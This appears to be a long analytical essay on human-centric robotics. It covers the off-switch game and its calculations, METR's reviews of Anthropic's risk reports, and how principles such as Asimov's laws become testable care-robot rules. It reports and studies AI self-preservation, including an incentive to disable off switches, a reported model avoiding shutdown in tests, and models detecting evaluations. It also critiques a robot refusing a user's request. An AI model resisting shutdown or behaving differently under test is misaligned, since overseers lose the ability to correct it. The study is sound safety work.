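He and colleagues want to build machines that reach human capabilities but avoid superintelligence. Taken literally, these aims contradict each other, because He and colleagues follow Bird and colleagues in using "superintelligence" for machines that reach human capabilities as well as for those that surpass them. The usual definition, which covers only machines beyond human level, removes the contradiction but leaves the practical problem that human level is not a natural stopping point. Chess programs passed it and kept improving, and a machine as good as a human engineer could help design a better machine.

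Their account of human-level intelligence is more modest than the phrase suggests. It comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, who singled out two human abilities. People can reason, converse and make decisions when their information is imprecise or incomplete. They can also perform many physical and mental tasks without measuring or calculating anything, such as carrying a full cup through a crowded room. A household robot could use both abilities without being more intelligent than its owner.

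He and colleagues also write that machines should have limited autonomy and that people should be able to take control at any point. The best way to reconcile their aims is to separate skill from independence. Developers would give robots human-level skill at the tasks people want done, but people would still set the goals and be able to stop the work. Even superhuman skill is acceptable if it is narrow, and He and colleagues welcome robots for jobs that need superhuman speed and precision. Developers must avoid building a machine that is better than people at almost everything and that people cannot control. In Xu's summary of Shneiderman's framework, greater autonomy likewise need not mean less human control.

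This reading fits most of the article, but He et al. also discuss a "general human-level intelligence" that would combine all of a robot's functions. They expected it to take "many more generations of research and innovation", which perhaps made the question of where to stop seem less urgent. Limiting a machine's independence also does not limit its influence. A machine that only gives advice cannot act by itself, but we may end up following its advice if it is usually better than our own judgement and we cannot check it.

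### Why control gets harder

He et al. recognise part of the problem when they warn that complex decisions reduce the quality of human input. Suppose a planning system directs 500 delivery robots across several hospitals and sends one carrying urgently needed blood by a longer route. The dispatcher cannot tell whether this is a mistake or whether the system has predicted a queue at the lifts. Overruling every surprising decision would lose the benefit of a better planner, but a dispatcher who never overrules the system has no real control over it.

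People can still control a system they do not understand if its results are quick and visible. A hospital can measure how long its delivery robots take without understanding how they choose each route. Checking results does not work when harm is slow to appear or easy to hide, as with a surgical robot whose technique causes complications ten years later.

A capable machine may also have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) explains why that could be difficult. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9, which rises to 1 if it disables the switch first. As co-author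 Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death.

An incentive to avoid being switched off matters only if the machine can work out what its off switch does and plan around it. In tests, at least one AI model has already acted to avoid a shutdown, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

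Researchers have looked for ways to remove a machine's incentive to avoid being switched off. Bird and colleagues describe work by Orseau and Armstrong, who modified some kinds of reinforcement learning so that the system does not learn to avoid interruptions. Riedl and Harrison suggested a button that moves the system into a simulated world, where it can keep collecting rewards without harming anyone. Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept a shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best makes the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. This protection is weak because an indifferent machine also has no reason to keep its switch working.

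### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the machine a positive reason to accept human control. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. Throwing them away is worth +10 to the owner if they are rubbish (probability 0.6) and −20 if the owner needs them (probability 0.4).

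- Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting for an owner who knows which papers matter yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful.

The robot does best by waiting, and it gains nothing by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

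Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e.

This is above zero only if *e* is below 6/14, or about 0.43. An owner who decides by tossing a coin has an error rate of 0.5, so waiting yields −1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

So far the robot's alternative to waiting is harmless. That changes as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

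| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is best if the human errs less than | If the human errs more often, the robot should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time | Switch itself off |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% of the time | Act at once |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time | Act at once |

A robot that is 99% confident therefore has reason to bypass anyone who makes more than two mistakes in a hundred. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

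But the robot's choice depends on its own estimate, which may be wrong, so a badly calibrated robot can bypass its owner when it needs correcting. Suppose it estimates 99% when the true figure is 60%, and the owner errs 5% of the time. The robot acts at once and loses 2 points on average, whereas waiting for the owner would have gained 5.3.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that asks about every sheet of paper saves its owner no work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but, past a certain point, makes the robot less useful. They also found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

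### What the game assumes

The result depends on the robot's objective really being the human's benefit, and building such a robot may be the hardest part. It also depends on the human's decision being informative. The robot defers because a press of the switch is evidence that the action was bad, not because a rule requires it.

In the original game, the robot learns what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. Critics raise a related objection, called "fully updated deference". Once a robot has learned all it can about our preferences, it has no uncertainty left that would lead it to defer. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, but Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that a robot with a mistaken model of what people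 might want could ignore a command to shut down.

The original analysis also used a rather simple model of human error, in which people mostly err when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. A designer would still have to estimate those statistics for real people.

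For superintelligence, the most important assumption is that the human can judge the proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. Even a robot helping a perfectly rational person then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it may have information the person lacks. In our example, the owner's error rate would approach 50% if the papers were in a language only the robot could read. The game gives a good reason to build machines that are uncertain about our preferences, but that uncertainty protects us less as their proposals become harder for us to judge.

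### Permanent control, learned preferences or a halt

One view is that people should always keep control of machines, however capable they become. Bird and colleagues report that the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, recommends always maintaining complete human control over AI. This would let people correct unforeseen mistakes, including mistakes in their own instructions. But complete control is hard to achieve if people cannot evaluate what they are approving. It also matters who has control, because an army of perfectly obedient robots would carry out any order its commander gave. Bird and colleagues cite Rahwan's proposal that society as a whole, not just an operator, should oversee systems with wide effects, such as software that drives millions of cars.

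Russell would rather change what machines aim for. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from people's behaviour. The off-switch game is a small model of this idea. The proposal is attractive because the machine's own objective gives it a reason to accept correction, so people do not have to rely entirely on restraints that a cleverer machine might evade.

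However, behaviour is an imperfect guide to preferences. Some people smoke when they would rather quit. A robot serving a family also has to deal with members who want different things. Russell's proposal also differs from how current robots work. Many learn to imitate demonstrations and contain no explicit estimate of what people prefer, and a manufacturer cannot simply add one.

Others want developers to stop before they reach superintelligence. This position is the closest to what He and colleagues say about the longer-term phase. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would still allow surgical robots and driverless cars, but it would be hard to enforce when each company or country fears that a rival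 will continue.

A slowdown in AI development has some support within the industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in an essay on 12 September 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division backed the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Companies can support a collective slowdown without promising to slow down alone, so their support is weak evidence that any of them will.

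Some researchers think this discussion distracts from present harms. According to Bird and colleagues, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) argue that research on emergency buttons focuses on hypothetical systems far more advanced than today's and neglects the problem of holding existing ones accountable. They also argue that a button comes too late if the system has already gone wrong. They propose instead that each system contain a hidden "ethical core" that continually tests the system's decisions in simulated worlds.

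Critics who say that superintelligence distracts from present dangers have a point, since a car that does not stop for pedestrians is dangerous now, whatever happens later. But work on the two problems often overlaps. Brakes that bypass the main software and accurate estimates of confidence are useful for both. The testing these critics favour also becomes less reliable as machines improve, because a capable system may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

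### How fast the software is improving

It is harder now than in 2018 to argue that superintelligence is too remote to worry about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at how fast a leading company is progressing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

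The estimate is uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, it was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, though it has little confidence in the exact share. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

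Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers speed up.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was, what used to take a year now takes a little over six months. Safety testing does not automatically speed up too. If a robot maker spent 18 months testing a model before installing it, the newest models would be ahead of it by what used to be almost three years of progress by the time the robot went on sale.

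People still direct the research. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's staff mainly use the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks that would halt progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that if the trend simply continues, AI would fully develop its own successors within a year. He adds that governments could stop the companies, or the companies could choose to stop. Given METR's caution about the trend, it is a weak basis for predicting a date, but it would be reckless to plan on the assumption that he is wrong.

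METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its current models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from pursuing goals people did not intend. The reviewers' best guess in October was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

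That conclusion is reassuring about 2026 but much less so about later years, because the main reason for it weakens as the models improve. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

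### What the US and China said

Human control now has support at the highest political level, at least in words. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

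These statements make it harder for either government to publicly defend an uncontrollable machine, but they do not specify what a human must be able to understand or do. An officer with three seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is only nominally "involved" in the decision, much as the operator in Tempe was only nominally in control of the car.

### Robot bodies are progressing more slowly

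METR's estimate concerns software, and robots may not be improving at the same rate. A program can attempt a coding task thousands of times and check each result automatically. A robot hand that needs ten seconds for each grasp can make at most 8,640 attempts a day, and it wears out. Simulation is much faster, but it does not perfectly reproduce how cloth folds or a wet glass slips. Humanoids still take more than twice as long as a skilled worker to load a car part, and the general-purpose care robot that Bird and colleagues called a distant research goal in 2020 is still not on sale.

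Better software may narrow this gap by improving simulators and writing control programs. Slow progress in robot bodies also gives only partial protection, because a superintelligent system would not need its own humanoid. It could persuade people to act for it, or take over networked machines, such as cars that receive software over the air.

Physical machines are easier for people to control than software in one respect. A program can be copied to another computer in minutes, but a robot arm is bolted in place and needs electricity to move. Robot makers can therefore build limits on force and speed into the hardware and install a power switch that no networked software can operate. These safeguards would still work if the planning software became far more intelligent than the robot's owner, unless it persuaded someone to remove them.

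## How is the principle turned into requirements that can be tested?

Engineers can't test whether a robot is "human-centric" as directly as they can test whether it stops within half a second. They first have to turn the principle into statements about what a particular robot will do in particular circumstances. He et al. call obeying Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics "the essential condition" for the robots they want, which suggests a minimum requirement.

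### Why nobody can test Asimov's laws as written

Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics in a short story in 1942. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. Under the second, it must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law. Under the third, it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the others.

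Suppose a woman who needs help getting dressed tells her care robot to open the curtains while she is undressed. The first law requires the robot to refuse if embarrassment counts as harm, and the second law requires it to obey if not. Two testers who define harm differently could therefore watch the robot do the same thing and disagree about whether it passed.

Physical harm is not much easier to define. In an example from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a home robot could protect its owner from traffic by keeping them indoors, but the owner might be harmed there too. The second law has a different gap because it gives every human the same authority, including a burglar who orders the robot to unlock the door.

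Programmers can test Asimov's laws once they have settled questions such as what counts as dangerous. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a robot predicts that a person is walking towards a dangerous place. Its planner generates points where the robot could intercept the person, a simulator predicts the outcome of each option, and another program ranks the options by the laws. The ranking is definite, but it depends on what the programmers chose to treat as dangerous.

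The laws also wrongly put the duty on the robot. In 2009, the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods pointed out that a robot is legally a product, so its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. Their alternative first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, which deals with the burglar. Their third lets a robot protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly.

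"Highest standards" is vague too, but an inspector can at least look for evidence that a company has tried to meet them. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders and operators to have a safety plan. They also complained that many robots had no built-in response to losing their radio signal. An inspector can test for such a response by cutting the signal and watching what the robot does.

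### Written rules for large models

Laws written in plain language are more practical now than in Asimov's time, because a large model can process them directly. Developers give the model a list of rules, often called a constitution, and test whether its judgements improve.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Google DeepMind, 2025) turns the principle into a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. The benchmark uses real images and hospital injury reports to create situations in which a robot could do something undesirable. A model's score is the share of its judgements that match people's. The best score was 84.3%, with a constitution that software had generated from such data. Scores were lower with no constitution or with rules that people had written, including Asimov's laws.

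*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests models on decisions that robots and AI systems face in 824 works of science fiction. The models' answers matched human judgements 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with a generated one. When the researchers added instructions meant to make the models misbehave, agreement was 23.3% without a constitution and 92.3% with one. The decisions in the original stories matched human judgements only 21.2% of the time, presumably because robots that behave well make less interesting stories.

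These scores suggest that written rules help, but the benchmarks measure only answers to questions. Earlier tests of vision-language-action models found that a robot can refuse an instruction in words while its arm carries it out. Both benchmarks date from March 2025, so current models may do better.

A robot could pass every collision test and still be hard to live with if it ignored everyday household rules and social norms. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark published in November, tests whether robots follow them. In one task, the robot may not handle a glass carafe and should fetch water in a plastic jug instead. In another, it has to ask permission before entering a closed private room. It should also say what it cannot do, change course when someone corrects it halfway through a task, and recognise when not to intervene.

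### From a value to a test

A robot maker needs requirements for its own robot, but benchmarks compare models on general situations. Xu uses a hierarchy that goes from principles to guidelines to product requirements. The table shows this hierarchy for the care robot and adds a test.

| Level | Care robot and curtains |
|---|---|
| Principle | Respect people's autonomy and privacy |
| Guideline | Follow the user's instructions, but avoid exposing them to view while they are undressed |
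| Product requirement | If an undressed user asks for open curtains, refuse and explain why within 3 seconds |
| Test | Make the request with a partly dressed mannequin in the chair, and record what the robot does and when |

Each step from principle to requirement makes the statement easier to test but also easier to dispute. For example, almost everyone accepts privacy as a principle, but many people might object to a robot that refuses to open their curtains to protect it.

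*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five stages. Developers list what the robot can sense and do, then write rules with the people it will affect and with specialists such as lawyers and ethicists. Software checks the rules for contradictions and gaps. Engineers build the rules into the robot, then verify that it follows them. A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the team cannot solve the problem, Calinescu and colleagues want the project to stop, and they count this as a good outcome.

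Engineers seem to apply such methods to ethics much less often than to safety and control, though the care robot's rules are an exception. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, collected 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 standards, reports and papers. These included requirements for status displays, control and recovery from failure, but the researchers found no case studies with ethical requirements. They were looking specifically for teamwork requirements, so they could easily have missed some.

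### The curtain rule

The curtain example comes from Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022). In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, they developed a method for writing rules that express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. The robot in their example helps people to dress.

The method starts with principles and looks for something concrete to represent each one. For this robot, following instructions represents autonomy, and not being seen undressed represents one part of privacy. The team then considers how each of the robot's abilities could affect these. Because the robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, respect for autonomy gives a simple rule, which is to open the curtains when the user asks. Privacy gives a reason for an exception. In the version used by Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Context-Oriented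 Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, the exception has an exception of its own:

- When the user asks for open curtains, open them,
- unless the user is undressed, in which case refuse and explain why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case give a warning and open them.

"Unless" can be ambiguous, so *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces it with a chain of "if", "then" and "else". With only two conditions, we can write out every case.

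| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains |
| No | No | Refuses and explains why |
| No | Yes | Gives a warning and opens the curtains |

The second row shows why precision matters. Under Casadei and colleagues' formula, the second exception counts only if the first also holds, so a distressed user who is dressed gets no warning. But they explain the formula by saying that the last exception whose condition holds is the active one. A programmer who followed that explanation would build a robot that warns a distressed user before opening the curtains even if the user is dressed. The extra warning is harmless here, but a similar mistake in a rule about medicines might not be.

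Whether the robot should refuse at all is also debatable. Human-centric AI is supposed to leave people in control, yet this robot overrules a woman in her own bedroom. She may want daylight before she dresses, and her window may overlook an empty field. The rule also gives her a reason to become upset, because the robot then opens the curtains. I would prefer a robot that points out that she is undressed and obeys if she confirms. For someone with advanced dementia, refusing may be kinder. The method cannot settle this question, but it makes the designers' choice clear enough for others to debate.

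The robot also has to determine whether the user is undressed, which is unclear if they are wearing a dressing gown. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A person in a dressing gown might be "dressed" to degree 0.7, and someone has to decide what degree is enough to count as dressed.

Finding out can invade her privacy, because the obvious sensor is a camera pointed at a woman getting dressed. But Calinescu and colleagues point out that a rule need not specify how the robot gets its information. A dressing robot could keep a record of which garments it has put on her. This would protect her privacy better, though the record would be wrong if she took off her blouse herself.

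### How software finds conflicts between rules

A real robot needs many rules, often written by people who never meet. Suppose a care specialist writes that the robot must open the curtains within 3 seconds of a request, and a lawyer writes that it must not open them while the user is undressed. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but they conflict if the user makes the request while undressed.

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, built a tool called SLEECVAL that finds such conflicts. It translates each rule into a mathematical description of the sequences of events that the rule allows. It then combines two rules and searches for a sequence from which nothing further can happen. For the two curtain rules, it finds this one:

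1. The user asks for open curtains.
2. The user is undressed.
3. Three seconds pass.

The first rule requires the curtains to be open before a fourth second passes, and the second forbids the robot from opening them, so no robot could obey both. The team can fix this by merging the rules into one with an exception, and then run the check again.

The first draft of the dressing robot's nine rules had 36 possible pairs, of which four conflicted and two were redundant, meaning that one rule added nothing to the other. The checks took under 30 seconds on a laptop. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, so 200 rules would make 19,900 pairs. Getir Yaman and colleagues estimate that checking these should take no more than tens of minutes. Finding four conflicts among only nine rules suggests that reading through a list of rules is a poor way to check it.

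Consistent rules can still be bad. The curtain rule applies only when someone makes a request. If the curtains are already open when the robot starts to undress the user, it can continue in view of the street without breaking any rule. Calinescu and colleagues use another tool to find such gaps. It checks the whole set of rules against a list of things that must never happen and things that must remain possible.

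One example is a home-care robot that calls for emergency support when it finds someone on the floor. The original rule, meant to respect autonomy, forbade the call unless the person agreed to it. But an unconscious person cannot agree, so the robot could not have called for help when it was most needed. The revised rule blocks the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot must therefore also be able to ask "Are you okay?" and detect whether the person answers.

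Even a corrected rule can be implemented wrongly in software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a safeguard that would run on the robot and block the call unless the person agrees, but they leave out the condition about responsiveness. A programmer who worked from that description would reintroduce the original fault, which is a good reason to verify the finished robot as well as the rules.

Verification can start with a model of the robot's software. In one design, the home-care robot finished fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The verification software found a sequence of events in which the robot called for help five minutes after the fall, although the rule allowed only four. The engineers could then correct the design before a real fall occurred.

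### Checking the robot in use

Casadei and colleagues describe how a robot can apply the curtain rule while it works. A program they call a context listener monitors the conditions in the rules. When the user takes off her shirt, the listener detects this, and a second program activates the "refuse and explain" version of the curtain task. If she then asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs that version instead of the default one. The rules are separate from the rest of the software, so a care home could change them without rewriting it.

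*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also applies nine SLEEC rules to an assistive care robot while it is operating. Enforcing rules during operation is particularly useful if a large learned model chooses the robot's actions, because nobody can list in advance everything the model might do.

Timing is difficult for all these systems. If the listener takes two seconds to detect that the shirt has come off, a request made in that time gets the wrong response. Consent, by contrast, can be checked too often. A robot's sensors update many times a second, but a person who agreed to something on Monday does not want to be asked again every few minutes, so someone has to decide how long each kind of consent lasts.

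The care home also needs to learn from how the robot performs in use. Suppose the robot's log contains 40 refusals in a month, and the user or her carers report that she was dressed for 30 of them. The robot followed its rule correctly each time, given its sensor readings, but it is still a nuisance, and no check of the rules would have found this problem.

### How many trials are enough?

Testers need to run trials to find out how often the robot mistakes an undressed person for a dressed one. The maker might want to claim, for example, that the robot wrongly opens the curtains in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests from an undressed user.

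If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A quick way to estimate this number is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at five minutes per trial |
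|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 28 years |

One failure does not prove that the claim is false, but the testers would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to support it. Even a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim, has a 26% chance of not passing the original test because it fails at least once in 3,000 trials.

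The trials must also include enough of the relevant cases, under varied conditions. If only one request in 50 comes from an undressed user, 3,000 ordinary requests include about 60 from undressed users. Sixty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate for such requests is below about 5%. Running 3,000 trials with the same mannequin in the same room provides little evidence about other bodies, clothes and lighting.

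Simulation can make large numbers of trials practical if it matches the real robot. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained on high-resolution simulated images will fail if the robot's actual camera has a lower resolution.

A software update may then invalidate the result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions against assuming that evidence about one configuration still holds after a material change. A new voice probably does not affect the robot's ability to recognise clothing, but a new vision model might. A maker that updates the vision model every month would need another 250 hours of trials each time, or 25 hours with ten robots in parallel.

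Keeping safeguards separate from the learned model has a strong practical advantage. If a simple, independent mechanism enforces a limit, the maker can replace the model without re-establishing everything. Such a mechanism is much easier to build for a speed limit than for a rule that depends on whether someone is dressed.

### Assurance cases and trustworthiness levels

No single test covers all of this, so engineers combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Part of the argument for the care robot might look like this.

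| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule suits the people it affects | Records of discussions with residents, families and staff | A new resident with different wishes |
| The robot can follow all its rules at once | Results of the conflict check | An additional rule |
| The robot recognises when a user is undressed | About 3,000 varied trials without a failure | A new camera or vision model |
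| Staff find out about mistakes | Logs, and a drill in which staff had to find a planted error | Nobody having time to read the logs |

The last column is the most useful because it shows which evidence to renew when something changes. The company selling the robot usually writes the assurance case, which is a weakness because it can produce an impressive document by proving the easy claims at length. An outside reviewer should therefore start with the claim that has the least support.

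*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale for comparing how strong a claim of trustworthiness the evidence about a robot supports. At T0, there is no substantiated claim. At T5, the evidence supports a claim that the robot stays trustworthy through updates and other changes, under proper supervision. The levels in between represent progressively stronger claims, based on the robot's capabilities and safety, the dependability of its hardware and software, the quality of the evidence, and how well people manage the robot in use.

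A level applies only to a particular robot, task, setting and assignment of authority over the robot. The care robot could therefore have a high level for fetching clothes and a low one for dressing people, which is more informative than calling the whole robot trustworthy. The scale, published in July 2026, is a proposal for comparison and research and cannot be used to certify a robot.

### Is the principle too vague to constrain anyone?

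Capel and Brereton mapped the research on human-centred AI in 2023 and described considerable ambiguity about what it means to design or evaluate such a system. If the term has no settled meaning, a company can apply it to almost any product.

As defenders of the principle can reply, broad principles are supposed to be vague, and the requirements derived from them need not be. This only partly answers the objection, because the principle rules out very little until somebody chooses between the values it contains. For example, one company could build a robot that protects the user's privacy by refusing to open the curtains, and another could build one that respects her autonomy by obeying. Both would have followed the method and could call their robots human-centric.

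A company has not met the principle of human-centric AI if it cannot explain how a user could stop its robot, or if it never consulted the people the robot affects. But a company that publishes only the principle commits itself to almost nothing. I think most of the constraint comes from publishing the requirements and the test results, because outsiders can then hold the company to them.

Precise rules can also seem more complete than they are. For example, a robot could follow the curtain rule perfectly while its maker sold recordings of the user's voice. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about privacy do not capture everything privacy involves. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates SLEEC rules into formal logic, still calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

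### When people want different things

Users, bystanders and employers often disagree about what a robot should do. For example, a woman who is undressed may want her care robot to open the curtains for daylight, while her neighbour would rather not see her and the care company wants to avoid complaints.

Even people in the same position disagree. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), some care-home residents were content for a robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first, so no single rule suits them all. A robot could store each resident's preference, but it would then hold more personal data, and the people interviewed put privacy ahead of personalised conversation.

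Discussion helps to find such differences but does not always resolve them. Townsend and colleagues warn that it may reveal deeper disagreement and that we may have to live with some moral conflicts, but they argue that consulting people still makes the result more legitimate. That seems right if the people consulted can change the outcome. If the care company has already bought the robots, residents may only be able to decide details such as whether a robot knocks or rings a doorbell.

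A reasonable approach is to let residents decide what mainly affects them, and to set limits that neither they nor the company can remove where others are at risk. For example, a resident could choose whether the robot knocks, but could not allow it to film visitors secretly. Setting these limits is both a political and an engineering decision.

### Animals and the environment

A principle about serving people leaves out animals. Asimov's laws, for example, would let a robot run over a dog unless the owner's grief counted as harm to a human. This omission already matters for robotic lawnmowers. In 2021, Rasmussen and colleagues tested 18 models on dead hedgehogs and found that every one had to touch the animal to detect it.

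Supporters of human-centric AI also care about the environment. He and colleagues want robots to reduce damage to the earth and help repair it, and the European and Japanese principles include sustainability. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes sustainability one of its five main categories, covering matters such as energy use and recycling materials. Its summary table of what governance should cover does not include animals.

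If the environment matters only because people depend on it, human-centric AI can include it without any change. Animals are harder to include, because their suffering seems to matter whether or not any person minds. The simplest solution would be to add a separate requirement to avoid harming them. Engineers could test it like the others, for instance by checking that a mower stops before its blades reach a hedgehog-sized object and does not run at night, when hedgehogs are active.

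### What a test of one robot can show

Concerns in the immediate phase are the easiest to test on a single robot. Testers can check what it records, whether it treats people differently in otherwise identical situations, whether it misleads them, and whether its explanations match what it did. Some questions require an audit of the robot's maker, since examining the robot does not reveal what the company does with the data.

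Product tests cannot address most concerns in the near- and medium-term phase. Testers can measure whether a warehouse robot forces the person beside it to work faster, but they cannot predict from those tests how many people the warehouse will employ next year. Product tests also cannot settle whether robots should have rights.

Engineers can already test some safeguards for the longer-term phase, such as a power switch that no software can override. But they cannot run 3,000 trials on a machine that does not exist yet, and results from today's robots may not apply to far more capable ones. The trial calculation also assumes that a machine behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if the machine can detect that it is being tested.

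## What do laws and standards make robot makers do?

Legal requirements matter because makers that write their own can leave out the inconvenient ones. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims in Article 1, using the language of the EU expert group's earlier guidelines. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it will not apply directly to AI used for safety in factory and warehouse robots. These robots come under a separate machinery law, and the EU has until August 2028 to add equivalent requirements to it.

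### When a robot's AI is high-risk

Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid relying on it too much, and override it. They must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. This is close to what He and colleagues ask for, and it suits robots that should not simply freeze, such as one halfway through lifting a nursing-home resident.

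The EU AI Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including sorting job applications and monitoring workers' performance. A robot's AI with none of the listed uses is high-risk only if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessor to check the product before sale.

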